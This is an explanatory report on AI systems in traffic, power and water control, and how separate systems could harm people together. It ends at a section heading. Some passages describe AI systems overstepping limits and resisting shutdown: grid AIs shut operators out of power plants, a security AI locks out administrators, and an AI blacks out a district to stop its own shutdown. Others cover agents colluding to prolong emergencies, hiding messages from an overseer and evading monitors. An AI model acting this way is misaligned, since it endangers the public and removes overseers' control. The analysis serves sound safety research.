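# AI Systems That Control Traffic and Civil Infrastructure: Scenarios of Coordinated Harm to People

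## How traffic, power and water are controlled, and what AI does there

AI systems now help run roads, vehicles, power grids, waterworks and air traffic. AI safety researchers, government planners and novelists have all described scenarios in which several of these systems act together and hurt people. For example, traffic signals and driverless cars jam the streets while the power fails, and ambulances cannot get through. In some scenarios, the systems share a fault and nobody intends any harm. In others, the AI systems pursue their own goals, or one system gains control of many. How credible each scenario is depends first on what the software can physically move and what could stop its commands from hurting someone.

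Operational technology is the hardware and software that monitors and controls physical equipment such as signals, valves and breakers. NIST, the US standards institute, lists industrial control, building automation and transportation systems as examples in its 2023 guide to securing this technology. Nearly all operational technology works by the same control loop.

### The control loop

At many city junctions, the sensor is a coil of wire under the asphalt of each approach. A car that stops above the coil changes its electrical properties, and a detector registers a waiting vehicle. Many cities use cameras or radar instead. The controller, a small computer in a steel cabinet by the kerb, receives the signal and checks its timing plan to see whether the cross street has had its minimum green, whether traffic is still arriving there, and whether the green has reached its maximum. When the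 plan allows, the controller ends the cross street's green, runs the yellow and a second or so of red on all sides, and gives the waiting car a green light. It does this through actuators, which are switches in the cabinet that feed current to the lamps. When the car drives off, the coil's electrical properties change back, giving the controller a new measurement to work from. An operator in a traffic centre across town can see the junction on a screen and change its timing plan, but doesn't approve each change of light.

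NIST distinguishes three ways of setting up a control system. In open loop, established settings fix the output, as when a traffic signal runs the same cycle all night even when the streets are empty. In closed loop, the output feeds back into the input, as when a coil in the road detects a waiting car and the signal changes to let it through. In manual mode, people control everything, as when a police officer directs traffic at a junction.

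A power grid has to keep generation equal to demand at every moment. When they differ, the frequency of the alternating current drifts from its target, which is 60 hertz in North America. Meters report the frequency and the flow on the lines. A control-centre computer compares these readings with their targets and every few seconds sends corrections to power stations, which raise or lower their output. In a slower loop, a dispatch program works out every few minutes the cheapest mix of generation that the lines can carry. In Texas, the grid operator ERCOT runs this program. It balances about 1,250 generating units for more than 27 million customers, according to ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025). Control systems are commonly layered this way, with the slower loop setting the target for the faster one. NIST gives cycle times from milliseconds to minutes.

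Chlorine dosing in a waterworks follows the same pattern. An analyser measures the chlorine left in the treated water, and a programmable logic controller (a rugged computer that runs a fixed list of instructions) compares the reading with the target and speeds up or slows down the dosing pump. The plant operator sets the target, answers alarms and can run the pump by hand.

### Degrees of delegation, and kinds of software

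None of these loops requires AI, and all of them leave a good deal to machines, though how much varies. An advisory system recommends an action, which a person then takes or refuses. From here on, "closed-loop control" means that software measures, decides and acts without a person approving each action. Someone may be watching and able to step in, like the operator in the traffic centre, or no one may be watching, as with the thermostat in an empty office.

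Staff who monitor an automated system can miss errors in its data. ERCOT found that most pricing anomalies in its real-time market came from wrong data going into the dispatch program, and that some of these errors could go undetected for over six months. The errors affected prices and hurt nobody, but the program was acting on them while professional staff watched it.

How much a system may do alone is separate from how it works inside. Most automation in infrastructure follows rules that an engineer wrote. A machine-learning model instead learns its rule from data. To forecast tomorrow's electricity demand, for example, it uses past records to learn how demand varies with temperature, hour and weekday. Large language models also learn from data, in their case vast amounts of text, and will attempt almost any task a user can describe in words. Their developers usually build in some randomness,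 so the same question may get two different answers, which is undesirable in a system that controls equipment such as valves. An AI agent is an AI system that takes a series of actions through tools to reach a goal. It might look something up in a manual, query a database, write and run a short program, and choose its next step based on the result.

Most of what infrastructure operators call AI is narrow, meaning it does one specific task. A demand forecaster, for example, is trained only to reduce its forecasting error. It cannot plan anything about ambulances, because nothing in its inputs, outputs or training refers to them.

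Even a narrow AI system can be misaligned, meaning that it pursues something different from what its developers or users want. For example, software that minimises the average delay at a junction will keep two cars on a side street waiting for a very long time unless somebody adds a constraint. RAND's *AI and the Future of the U.S. Electric Grid* describes a harsher case, in which an AI system improves grid performance by diverting energy away from older, less efficient homes. Neither case requires hostility. Agents with general tools widen the range of the problem, since they may reach their goals by routes that their developers never thought to forbid.

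In *Principles for the secure integration of artificial intelligence in operational technology*, nine national agencies led by CISA in the United States and ASD's ACSC in Australia describe where different kinds of software tend to sit inside a utility. They use the Purdue model, a standard diagram that ranks industrial equipment from field devices at level 0 up to business networks at levels 4 and 5. Predictive machine learning typically sits at levels 0 to 3, where some newer controllers already run a small pre-trained model that spots anomalies or balances load. Language models typically sit at levels 4 and 5, often working on data that the utility has exported from the plant.

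### What acts and what advises in 2025 and 2026

Adaptive signal systems such as SCATS, from Sydney, and SCOOT, from Britain, have automatically retimed whole networks of junctions since around 1980. Both use detector counts and follow optimisation rules that people wrote, and engineers monitor them. Google's Green Light, which is newer and draws on navigation data, only suggests timing changes, and city engineers decide whether to make them.

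Robotaxis are the main exception to this caution. A Waymo car uses learned models to steer, brake and choose its path many times a second on public streets, with nobody at the wheel. Company staff can give guidance when a car cannot resolve a scene, but they do not drive it, and no one watches each car continuously. Of the systems discussed here, robotaxis are the only ones that can themselves hit a pedestrian, and they come closest to closed-loop control without human monitoring.

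Grid operators have moved much more slowly. ERCOT's review lists two learned forecasting tools in use, one for the charge held in the grid's batteries and one for large loads that can vary their consumption. A third, for catching pricing errors, is still in development. All three produce information for people to read. ERCOT attributes the slow adoption partly to the difficulty of explaining what learned models do. Its list of possible future uses includes language models that recommend load shedding in an emergency, which means deliberately cutting off some customers to keep the power on for the rest. An operator would still carry out the shedding.

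The picture is similar at other American utilities. Stewart, Yockey and colleagues (2025), in *Adoption of AI in the Utility T&D Sector*, a white paper from Idaho National Laboratory, write that the industry is still cautious about fully autonomous optimisation by AI. California's grid operator, for instance, is piloting an assistant that reads free-form outage reports and picks out what the people scheduling the work need to know. Their main example of closed-loop success is Entergy Louisiana, where an AI system using smart-meter data has reportedly prevented 536 outages, partly by rerouting power automatically. It is hard to tell how far that number reflects control by AI, because part of the system's work is advising crews which transformers to replace before they fail, and utilities were already rerouting power automatically with fixed rules well before they had machine learning.

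More AI runs without human supervision on the customer's side of the power grid. RAND modelled two applications that are starting to be used. One adjusts heating and cooling in commercial and industrial buildings, and the other shifts demand to cheaper hours, for example by delaying a washing machine until evening. Each decision affects very little power, but a great many made at once could affect a lot.

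Water treatment has the fewest examples of AI in direct control. Dosing and pumping have run in closed loop on fixed rules for decades, and the learned models that water companies advertise mostly forecast demand, look for leaks, or suggest doses and pump schedules to an operator.

No public register counts these systems, so any estimate of their overall share is a judgement. Infrastructure contains a lot of software that acts on its own and a growing amount that learns, but fairly little seems to do both outside robotaxis and building energy management.

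General-purpose agents are mostly still in research. The 278 AI projects that the US Department of Energy announced in July 2026 included a "Scalable Agentic Grid Engine" for local distribution networks, according to POWER's *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden*. Language models have come closer to the control room, as assistants. Choi, in *Control Room of the Future*, presents one that helps operators interpret alarms and runs on the utility's own premises. Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a review of research on AI and critical infrastructure, describe frontier AI (their term for large general-purpose models and agents) as increasingly deployed in settings that support such infrastructure. That is fair if "support" is understood as distinct from control, because the deployments that utilities themselves document are largely assistants, forecasters and chatbots.

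An AI system that only gives advice may still determine what operators do. Thapa and colleagues describe a hypothetical case in which someone tampers with the documents behind a grid operator's AI assistant. The assistant recommends an unsafe but plausible switching action. The operator, who formally makes the decision, is short of time and tired of alarms, and accepts the recommendation because it looks like normal procedure. CISA and ASD's ACSC worry that, over time, staff who rely on AI will miss whatever it misses and lose the skill to run equipment by hand. New York's auditors cited a "growing dependency" in utilities' use of AI, according to Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector*.

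### Safety interlocks

All control software eventually fails, so engineers do not rely on it alone. A safety interlock is a simple, separate device that blocks a dangerous state regardless of what the software commands.

The cabinet at the junction contains a device that American traffic engineers call a conflict monitor, which is separate from the controller that times the lights. It measures the voltage on the lamp circuits and compares the greens that are lit with a fixed list of those that may show together. If two conflicting greens stay lit for about half a second, the monitor overrides the controller and sets the whole junction flashing, typically red, until a technician resets it. It does this whether the conflict came from a faulty timing program, a botched update or a malicious command.

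On the grid, the corresponding device is the protective relay. It measures the current on a line, and if the current stays above a set limit for a set time, it signals a circuit breaker to open before the wire overheats, sags into a tree or damages equipment. The relay operates without a command from the control centre, and it acts sooner when the current is higher.

Both devices block a state that one instrument in one place can detect, so they don't prevent other kinds of harm. Every junction in a city can show lawful lights while bad timing gridlocks the streets, making an ambulance just as late as if the lamps had failed. Flashing red also slows traffic because drivers must take turns, which is a nuisance at one junction but would be an emergency at two hundred. The relay protects the line by taking it out of service. The power it carried shifts to neighbouring lines, which have their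 own relays, and customers beyond the break may lose power. Nothing in a relay limits how long the outage lasts, and NIST names water treatment, wastewater collection and refineries among the services that depend on the grid.

The separation between interlock and software can also weaken. Many modern relays are themselves small computers with adjustable settings. Stewart and colleagues list, among the AI products on the market, software that adjusts protection settings automatically as grid conditions change, though a product's being on the market doesn't establish that any utility uses it. If one did, the relay's limit would depend on the kind of software it is meant to check. Stewart and colleagues suggest that autonomous protection may need fallback and manual arrangements for this reason. CISA and ASD's ACSC go further on language models, advising flatly against letting them make safety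 decisions in operational technology.

### Separate owners, shared suppliers

No single control system runs all this equipment. Cities, counties and states own traffic signals, often with a different system on each side of a municipal boundary. Private companies own the robotaxis. According to NIST, thousands of public and private utilities and rural cooperatives deliver electricity in the United States. Their shared network has some 50 million transformers and 7 million miles of wire, a national laboratory scientist told an audience, as reported by POWER. This fragmentation is expensive, but it also means that a fault or an intruder in one organisation's controls does not automatically reach another's.

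The owners increasingly share suppliers. Cloud computing is the most contested case. The large grid operators keep their controls out of the cloud because of security standards from NERC, the body that sets reliability rules for the North American grid. Slides in *Generative AI for Grid Operations* (2025), from the US national laboratory NLR, state that the rules currently allow no cloud service, while ERCOT writes more cautiously of a limited ability to use one. Smaller utilities face lighter regulation, and Stewart and colleagues report that many of them have adopted cloud technology rapidly. These utilities also tend to buy AI ready-made inside other products, and they have little power to make a vendor change it. The larger operators may also adopt the cloud eventually. Pacific Northwest National Laboratory is testing AI decision aids with Amazon Web Services in a partly cloud-based copy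 of a control-room environment, as AZoM's *PNNL Utilizes Neuro-Symbolic AI to Manage Rapid Data Center Loads* reports.

Grid operators have long depended on communications networks. They monitor and control distant substations over radio links, fibre and telephone lines, some of which belong to other companies. Without these links, a control centre cannot monitor the substations or send them commands.

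AI is the newest thing these systems have in common. Stewart and colleagues note that Itron, which makes electricity meters, is adding AI hardware to a platform that supports more than 13 million devices. Air Space Intelligence (2026) announced in May that it would supply decision support to National Grid, a utility that serves more than 20 million people in New York and Massachusetts. The company also claims that its platform manages over 40 per cent of US air traffic at major airlines. Both of the company's figures come from a press release, and both uses are advisory. Still, an airline and an electric utility would not once have shared a software supplier of this kind.

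Thapa and colleagues call the result common-mode exposure, meaning that one compromised model, library or update can affect every organisation that relies on it. Operators lack mature tools for listing what their AI products depend on. It is much less certain how far failures spread through these shared dependencies. Of the 226 sources that the review retained, 157 concern new capabilities for attack and defence, and only 23 concern failures that spread from one system to another.

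## What counts as loss of control, coordination and harm

If traffic signals, a robotaxi fleet and part of a power grid fail on the same evening, people may call it an accident, an attack or AI out of control. Each label implies a different cause and remedy. "Out of control" is the hardest to define because researchers use it to mean several things.

### Loss of control

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, defines loss of control as a situation in which one or more general-purpose AI systems operate outside anyone's control, and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. An agent that ignores its instructions until a technician switches it off meets only the first of these conditions. A narrow model that times traffic signals falls outside the definition, however badly it performs, because it is not a general-purpose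 system.

Bengio and colleagues focus mainly on active loss of control, in which AI systems undermine the people overseeing them. They largely set aside passive loss of control, in which people rely on AI for so many decisions that they are no longer in control. Active loss of control requires AI systems that can undermine control, have a tendency to do so, and are deployed where they have the opportunity. Energy grids are their first example of a critical setting. In February 2026 they judged that existing AI systems posed no immediate risk of active loss of control.

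RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) defines loss of control as a failure of human oversight to adequately constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI, with unintended and potentially catastrophic consequences. The definition doesn't specify how hard recovery must be. If an AI agent that schedules grid maintenance took a hospital's supply line out of service and the operator needed an hour to notice, RAND's definition would arguably cover it, since oversight failed and patients could have died. The Safety Report's definition would not, because the operator could simply put the line back in service.

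The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models is broader still. It refers to people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. Read literally, that covers incidents that already happen. In *The Loss of Control Playbook*, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) give the example of a coding assistant that wiped a production database despite instructions not to change anything. They doubt the code's drafters had such cases in mind.

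Stix and colleagues at Apollo Research compared existing definitions of loss of control and found that they differed on how capable the AI must be, whether control or oversight fails, and whether recovery is possible. They therefore searched 130 works for scenarios instead. Forty scenarios fitted at least one of four definitions taken from policy documents, and only 12 gave enough detail to estimate the economic cost.

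Apollo placed these 12 scenarios on two dimensions. Severity is how many people an event affects and how badly, and persistence is how hard the harm is to interrupt once it has begun. Stix and colleagues used the same estimate of economic cost for both, so the 12 points all fall on one line, and the graph cannot show that a blackout is severe but over by morning. They divided the line into three bands. "Deviation" covers events below about $1.4 billion, a threshold they adapted from a US government risk assessment. "Bounded" loss of control is very damaging but possible to contain, and "Strict" loss of control is permanent and affects all of humanity. Eight of the 12 scenarios are Bounded and four are Strict.

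Infrastructure is the main subject of two scenarios, both Bounded and both by Kalra and Boudreaux of RAND. In one, AI systems that balance the power grid impose longer and longer blackouts. People buy batteries, which raises demand, and some of the systems respond by taking over power plants and shutting out their operators. In the other, a cybersecurity AI used across many sectors comes to treat human delay as a risk and locks administrators out, until hospitals and ports are operating very slowly. Apollo estimates that the blackouts would cost $2.26 trillion and the lockout $13.3 trillion. The range for the lockout is $1.28 trillion to $25.4 trillion, which Apollo calculated by scaling up the costs of two hurricanes to the whole United States. These estimates are very rough, and Apollo did not estimate how likely the scenarios are.

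The lockout scenario also exposed a gap in the earlier wording of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), which required that there be "no clear path to regaining control". Stix and colleagues pointed out that this left it unclear whether a case counts as loss of control if recovery is possible but slow and very expensive. The 2026 wording counts such cases.

"Loss of control" can also refer to losing control of either the AI system or the infrastructure it runs. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) argues that most definitions never say what control is, and that people can lose it through AI disruption alone, without any AI system gaining it. For example, a city could lose control of its streets because its signal software had crashed. That would be serious, but software that has stopped running is not operating outside anyone's control.

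Below, loss of control means a state in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is very costly or impossible. This definition follows the 2026 Safety Report but also includes narrow systems, since a large number of them might in principle meet both conditions.

### Coordination

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) classifies failures among AI agents by the agents' goals and whether people want them to cooperate. Miscoordination happens when agents with the same goal fail to achieve it together. Conflict happens when agents with different but overlapping goals reach one result when another would have been better for some of them and worse for none. Collusion happens when agents cooperate where people don't want them to.

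Their example of miscoordination involves emergency vehicles. They trained one language model on American driving rules, which require drivers to pull over to the right, and another on Indian rules, which they described as requiring drivers to pull over to the left. In 40 simulated scenes, the two models failed to clear a path 31 times, compared with twice for models without this training. The result shows that two systems can block an ambulance while both are trying to let it through, but it is weak evidence of how often real robotaxis would fail, because the models were choosing actions from descriptions of a scene.

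Conflict could arise, for example, if energy managers in neighbouring buildings each bought cheap power for their own owner and together overloaded the local line. Hammond and colleagues cite tests by Piatti and colleagues in which language models shared a fishery, a pasture or a limit on pollution. Even the best models of 2024 exhausted the shared resource in nearly half of the runs.

These categories assume that agents pursue their goals competently. Hammond and colleagues treat incompetence and vulnerability separately, as risk factors, and leave out anything a single AI system could do alone in much the same way. Infrastructure scenarios include both, so it is more useful here to order five cases by degree of agency, from none to a great deal.

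In a common-cause failure, several systems fail together because they share a part, a supplier, a model or an input. This can happen without any intent or decision on their part. Hammond and colleagues expect AI to make such failures more common, because few companies can afford to train the most advanced models, so many agents will run on the same ones. The 2026 Safety Report notes that evidence of this from deployed systems is still limited.

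A cascade is a failure that spreads because one system's output or load falls on the next. A protective relay can start one by disconnecting an overloaded line, which shifts its power to the neighbouring lines. Bad information can spread in a similar way. Hammond and colleagues had a language model repeatedly rewrite 100 news articles in different styles, and tested after each round how well it could answer factual questions from the text. Correct answers fell from about 96 per cent to under 60 per cent by the eighth rewrite.

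Correlated behaviour occurs when similar systems make the same choice at the same time without communicating. The result can be harmful even if each choice is sensible and nothing has broken. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (2025) describes such herding among AI agents in a smart grid. *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) uses the term primary monoculture for agents that are similar from the start, and strategic monoculture for agents that converge because they benefit from matching one another. Some decision theorists argue that an agent facing near-copies of itself should cooperate with them, because they will probably choose as it does. Agents that reason this way could coordinate without communicating.

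AI systems collude when two or more of them pursue a joint aim against the interests of the people they serve, who include the public when the systems run a road or a grid. Researchers disagree about what else collusion requires. *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (2026) cites a common definition that requires a secret agreement, an intention to work together, and a benefit at a victim's expense. It adds that the agents must communicate, at least implicitly. The July 2026 incident, in which OpenAI's test agents attacked the company Hugging Face, doesn't clearly meet this definition, since it isn't obvious that the agents gained anything. Hammond and colleagues use a broader definition because intent is hard to ascribe to simple software.

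One example is German petrol stations, many of which adopted pricing algorithms from 2017. According to Hammond and colleagues, margins rose by 28 per cent where two stations competed. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) puts the increase at roughly 36 per cent in markets with two or three stations. The algorithms could not exchange messages, but each could observe the others' prices and evidently learned that undercutting them was unprofitable.

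In a single-controller takeover, one AI system, or copies of it, takes control of many separately owned systems. There may be thousands of copies, and they may look from outside like a conspiracy. *Paths to failure* (2023), a forum post from a project at the AI Safety Camp research programme, counts them as a single AI as long as they all work towards the same goal. A takeover requires more capability than any of the other cases, because the controller has to get into each owner's equipment and keep control of it while the owners try to get it back.

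A sixth case, misuse, falls outside this order because the aim belongs to people, who direct AI systems in an attack. The AI may do most of the work, but someone still controls it, even if it is the wrong person. However, the 2026 Safety Report notes that someone could deliberately instruct an AI system to undermine human control. If the attackers could no longer stop the system, their misuse would have become loss of control.

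### Harm

Harm here means death, injury or illness, including indirect harm, such as the death of a patient in an ambulance stuck in traffic. It may be the aim, as when an attacker wants people to die. It may be a means to another aim, as when an AI system blacks out a district to stop staff from reaching the switch that would turn it off. Or it may be a side effect, when a system pursues another goal that doesn't include protecting the people it affects.

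In most researchers' scenarios, harm is a means or a side effect. None of the 12 outcomes that Stix and colleagues quote involves an AI system that wants suffering for its own sake. In the harshest, from a scenario by Kokotajlo and colleagues, an AI kills almost everyone because it finds humans "too much of an impediment", so the harm is a means. Harm is a side effect in both infrastructure scenarios, because the grid systems are trying to balance supply and demand and the cybersecurity AI is trying to prevent incidents.

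If harm is a side effect of how a system pursues its goal, a well-chosen constraint may be enough to prevent it, such as a rule that hospitals keep their power. But a system that uses harm as a means to its goal has a reason to look for a way around the constraint.

Apollo's bands are a poor guide to harm in this sense because they measure damage in dollars. To estimate the cost of one pandemic scenario, Stix and colleagues valued a life at $50,000. At that rate, it would take 28,000 deaths to reach the $1.4 billion threshold. A blackout that killed several hundred people in a heatwave could therefore count as a Deviation if its other costs were modest. Stix and colleagues put an AI agent that made an online purchase without asking in the same band.

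### Three tests

Hammond and colleagues note that when two systems' decisions match more often than chance would explain, the reason may be communication or a common cause. This suggests two possibilities for an investigator to check.

A third question for an investigator is whether the other systems would adapt to keep the outcome going if engineers corrected one of them. In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, Gruetzemacher (2026) separates accidental from adversarial loss of control. Accidental dynamics stop once someone breaks the link between the systems, whereas an adversary adapts and works against the response. He recommends automatic circuit breakers for the accidental kind and planned escalation for the adversarial kind.

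| Case | Shared cause? | Communication? | Would the rest adapt to keep it going? | Place in Hammond and colleagues' taxonomy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common-cause failure | Yes | No | No | Risk factor |
| Cascade | Not needed, since each failure causes the next | Not needed, though load or data passes along | No | Risk factor |
| Correlated behaviour | Yes, similar design and similar input | No | No | Risk factor, or conflict if the goals differ |
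| Collusion | Not needed | Yes, in messages or through actions | Yes | Collusion |
| Single-controller takeover | Yes, the controller | Yes, as commands or between copies | Yes | Mostly out of scope |
| People directing AI in an attack | Yes, the attackers | Yes, as instructions | Yes, while the attackers persist | Risk factor (security) |

Two of these columns are harder to fill in from evidence than they look. An empty message log does not rule out communication. Hammond and colleagues cite an experiment in which GPT-4, now an old model, passed hidden messages to another model undetected by an equally capable overseer 26 per cent of the time. Monitoring works best against open collusion, and *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* warns that training agents against the monitor would encourage them to collude in ways that are harder to detect.

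Adaptation can also be mistaken for coordination, because every closed-loop controller adapts. If engineers repair one junction, traffic shifts and the neighbouring signals change their timing, which may move the jam two streets away even though each signal is only responding to its own detectors. Such a change is evidence of a joint aim only if it restores the harmful outcome in a way that each system's ordinary task does not explain.

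### One evening, six explanations

In a hypothetical scenario, it is 38 degrees at half past six on a July evening. In one district of a city, the traffic signals switch to flashing red, 40 robotaxis stop in the road and 20,000 homes lose power. An ambulance takes half an hour to make a six-minute journey, and the patient dies. What people on the pavement can see would fit any of the six cases.

The incident could be a common-cause failure, in which a faulty update to a shared software component reached the city, the robotaxi company and the utility at 6.29. If so, the update would appear in all three organisations' logs just before the trouble began. A neighbouring district that had not yet installed it would be running normally, and removing the update would end the problem.

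In a cascade, the heat alone can start the failures. Air conditioners overload a power line and a relay disconnects it. The signals switch to battery power and flash red, and the robotaxis stop at junctions they cannot interpret. The main evidence of a cascade is the order of events. The line fails first, then the signals within seconds and the cars over several minutes, and each failure explains the next.

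Suppose instead that the price of electricity dropped at 6.30, and thousands of building energy management systems of the same design began cooling in the same minute. That would be correlated behaviour, as would robotaxis running the same model all making the same cautious choice at a junction with flashing signals. Investigators would find nothing broken and no messages between the systems. A single copy of the software, given the recorded inputs, would make the same choice again. The event would also be partly a cascade, since the overloaded power line disabled the traffic signals. Real events would probably be mixtures like this.

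Collusion requires a more elaborate scenario. Each of the three organisations has an AI agent whose owner scores its performance, excluding time spent in a declared emergency. The agents have learned to prolong emergencies together, and the patient's death is a side effect. The evidence would be messages between the agents, or a pattern in the timing of their actions that carried information. The evidence would be stronger if the city reset its own agent and the other two then acted out of character in a way that brought the emergency back, because a shared fault would no longer explain what happened.

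In a takeover, a single AI system sends commands to the signals, the cars and the grid. The three organisations that run them would find commands that no employee had issued, and could trace them to one source only by comparing records. When technicians restored the signals, the AI would send new commands by another route.

An attack by people using AI could leave the same traces in the equipment as an attack by an AI system outside human control. Establishing who or what caused the event would then depend on records of what people told the AI system to do, and on whether the attack stopped when they wanted it to. A ransom note would suggest that people were responsible, though an AI system could write one too.

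The evening does not count as loss of control if crews have everything running again by midnight at ordinary cost, even if an AI system caused it. However, Gruetzemacher's accidental category includes AI systems that use up energy or other critical resources while interacting too fast for people to intervene. An unplanned chain of reactions between AI systems could therefore count as loss of control if stopping it meant shutting down the grid for weeks.

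## How separate systems fail together without a shared aim

Common-cause failures, cascades and correlated behaviour can make separate systems fail together without any intention, and all three have already happened in real infrastructure. A simple engineering formula for common-cause failure shows why separate systems can be much less independent than they look.

### The beta-factor model

Engineers usually install spares to keep a service running through breakdowns. This works well unless one event can disable all the spares, which is called a common-cause failure. Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, trace the methods for estimating this danger to the nuclear industry, where the first guideline dates from 1975. The NRC, the US nuclear regulator, has found that when something at a plant falls below standard, much of the risk often comes from a higher potential for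 common-cause failure.

The simplest of these methods, the beta-factor model, divides each system's failures into those that affect it alone and those that come from a cause it shares with the whole group. The probability that every system fails is then roughly:

P(all n fail) ≈ βp + ((1 − β)p)ⁿ

Here n is the number of systems, p is each system's probability of failing in a given period, and β (beta) is the fraction of its failures that come from the shared cause. The first term, βp, is the probability that the shared cause occurs. The second term is the probability that all n systems fail separately.

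Suppose five systems each have a 1 per cent chance of failing in a year (these numbers are invented). If their failures are independent, β is zero and the probability that all five fail in the same year is 0.01⁵, or 10⁻¹⁰, which is once in ten billion years. If one failure in twenty comes from a shared cause, β is 0.05. The probability that a shared cause disables all five is then 0.05 × 0.01, or 5 × 10⁻⁴, which is once in 2,000 years. The probability that all five fail independently is about 8 × 10⁻¹¹, which is negligible by comparison. The shared cause makes losing all five about five million times more likely, although each system is as reliable as before.

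Adding spare systems hardly reduces the risk that all of them fail. With the same β, the probability of every system failing within a year is 5.9 × 10⁻⁴ for two systems and 5.0 × 10⁻⁴ for five. These annual figures also understate the difference between independent and shared-cause failures, because five independent failures would probably fall in different months, while a shared cause tends to make every system fail at once.

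The model is crude because it assumes that a shared cause disables the whole group. PTC's *Beta Factor Model*, a help page for reliability software, explains that a real shared cause may spare some systems. The model was also meant for spares that do the same job, so applying it to a city's signals, grid and robotaxis together goes beyond its intended use. Engineers normally estimate β from failure records or from checklists that experts score, but AI in infrastructure has few failure records so far, so the 0.05 above is only an illustration.

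### The faulty update of July 2024

On 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike, an American cybersecurity company, sent its customers a faulty file that crashed Windows computers around the world. Insurance Journal (2024) reported that the failure grounded flights, forced broadcasters off air and left people without access to healthcare or banking.

CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a miscount. The company's program runs on each customer's computers and regularly receives new files of rules for detecting attacks. One type of rule could refer to 21 pieces of information, but the program supplied only 20. The error stayed hidden for months because earlier rules of this type accepted anything in the twenty-first place, so the program never had to read it. A rule in the new file required a particular value there. The program tried to read the missing item and,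 because it runs in the core of Windows, the whole computer crashed.

CrowdStrike checked its files before release, but the checking tool also expected 21 pieces of information, so it passed the file. A check will miss errors caused by an assumption it shares with the thing it checks. An operator would have the same problem if it used one copy of an AI model to do a job and another copy to review the result.

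This was a common-cause failure that did not involve AI. CrowdStrike's product includes learned models, but the faulty file contained pattern-matching rules written by engineers, which the company describes as separate from its AI.

The CrowdStrike update affected about 8.5 million computers, less than 1 per cent of those running Windows, according to Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024). Microsoft attributed the wide impact to the many critical services that used CrowdStrike. A supplier can therefore have a small share of the whole market but a large share of hospitals or airlines. Backup computers offered no protection if they ran the same program and received the same file.

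The repair was simple but slow. TechRadar's *Microsoft believes 8.5 million devices were affected by CrowdStrike update outage* explains that technicians had to apply it to each computer by hand unless their organisation could automate it. The number of CrowdStrike's Windows programs online took until 29 July to return to about 99 per cent of its earlier level. CrowdStrike now releases such files in stages, so that a bad one should reach only a few customers before somebody notices.

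### One AI model, many operators

An AI model shared by many operators can raise β in the same way, through a bad update. It can also cause a joint failure when nobody has changed anything, because identical copies tend to make the same mistake on the same kind of input.

In a heatwave hotter than any in the training data, five neighbouring utilities that used different models to forecast demand would probably make errors of different sizes, with some forecasts too high and others too low. If all five used the same model and its forecast was too low, they would all be short of power on the same afternoon, and each would try to buy from neighbours that had none to spare.

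An operator may not know that its system uses the same model as another operator's. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) describes a supply chain in which major cloud companies provide general AI capabilities and other firms build them into specialised products. No company in the chain has a complete picture of how the whole system works. A city might buy traffic signal software from one vendor while the local utility buys an outage assistant from another, and both products might run on the same model.

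Using more than one supplier makes a total failure much less likely. Suppose three of the five invented systems run on one model and two on another, with β at 0.05 within each group and no shared causes of failure between the groups. The probability that all five fail in the same year is then about 3 × 10⁻⁷, about 1,700 times lower than with a single model. However, with two shared models, the chance that at least one takes down its group doubles, from 1 in 2,000 a year to 1 in 1,000. Most cities would probably accept more frequent partial failures in exchange for fewer total ones, since a district that still has power and working signals can help the one that doesn't.

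The improvement depends on how different the suppliers are. If one failure in 500 comes from something both models rely on, such as a cloud service or a software library, the probability of losing all five rises to about 2 × 10⁻⁵. That is still 25 times lower than with a single supplier, but nearly 70 times higher than if the models had nothing in common. Operators who want diversity may also have few advanced models to choose from.

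### The blackout of August 2003

A cascade can spread between systems that share only a connection. In *Risk Assessment*, Rausand classes this as an intrinsic dependency, meaning that whether one component works depends on the state of others. For example, three parallel power lines might each carry 60 megawatts and have a capacity of 100. If one fails, the other two carry 90 each, which is safe. If a second fails, the last line has to carry all 180, and its relay disconnects it.

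On 14 August 2003 a similar failure cut power across eight US states and Ontario, an area of about 50 million people. Parts of the United States had no power for four days, and parts of Ontario had rolling blackouts for more than a week. Estimates of the cost in the United States range from $4 billion to $10 billion.

According to the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004), the grid in northern Ohio was secure at 15:05 that day and could have withstood any one of more than 800 possible faults. Over the next hour, three high-voltage lines belonging to FirstEnergy, an Ohio utility, shut down after touching trees that the company had failed to keep trimmed. The Task Force calls this failure the common cause of the three outages, which set off the cascading blackout.

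Grid operators are supposed to be ready for the next fault within 30 minutes of the last, even if they have to cut power to some customers. FirstEnergy's operators did not do this because they did not understand how bad the situation was. Their alarm system had failed, and they had no backup. Judging by the control-room logs, one operator knew of the failure at 14:14 and a colleague at another desk learned of it only at 15:45, though staff may have written these entries later.

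At 16:05:57 a relay disconnected another major line, which had no fault on it. This type of relay compares voltage with current, because a short circuit makes the voltage drop and the current surge. This time the voltage was low and the current high only because so much power had shifted onto the line, but the relay could not distinguish this from a short circuit. Over the next five minutes, relays of the same kind disconnected another 13 important lines. By 16:13 more than 508 generating units at 265 power plants had shut down.

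Each relay worked as its designers intended, but together the relays made the blackout much larger. The Task Force calls them "the common mode of failure that accelerated the geographic spread of the cascade". Without them, the lines might have stayed in service for another 15 minutes to an hour, until they overheated and sagged into something. That might have given operators time to recognise the problem and cut demand. Interlocks that protect individual equipment can therefore make matters worse for the people who depend on the grid.

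The cascade stopped partly because the failing lines cut the north-east off from the rest of the eastern grid, so the power surges could not spread further. Most of New England kept its electricity because it had enough generation of its own and automatic equipment quickly cut some demand to match supply.

AI had no part in any of this. The failures involved untrimmed trees, a broken alarm, poor planning and relays with fixed settings.

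### The San Francisco power cut of December 2025

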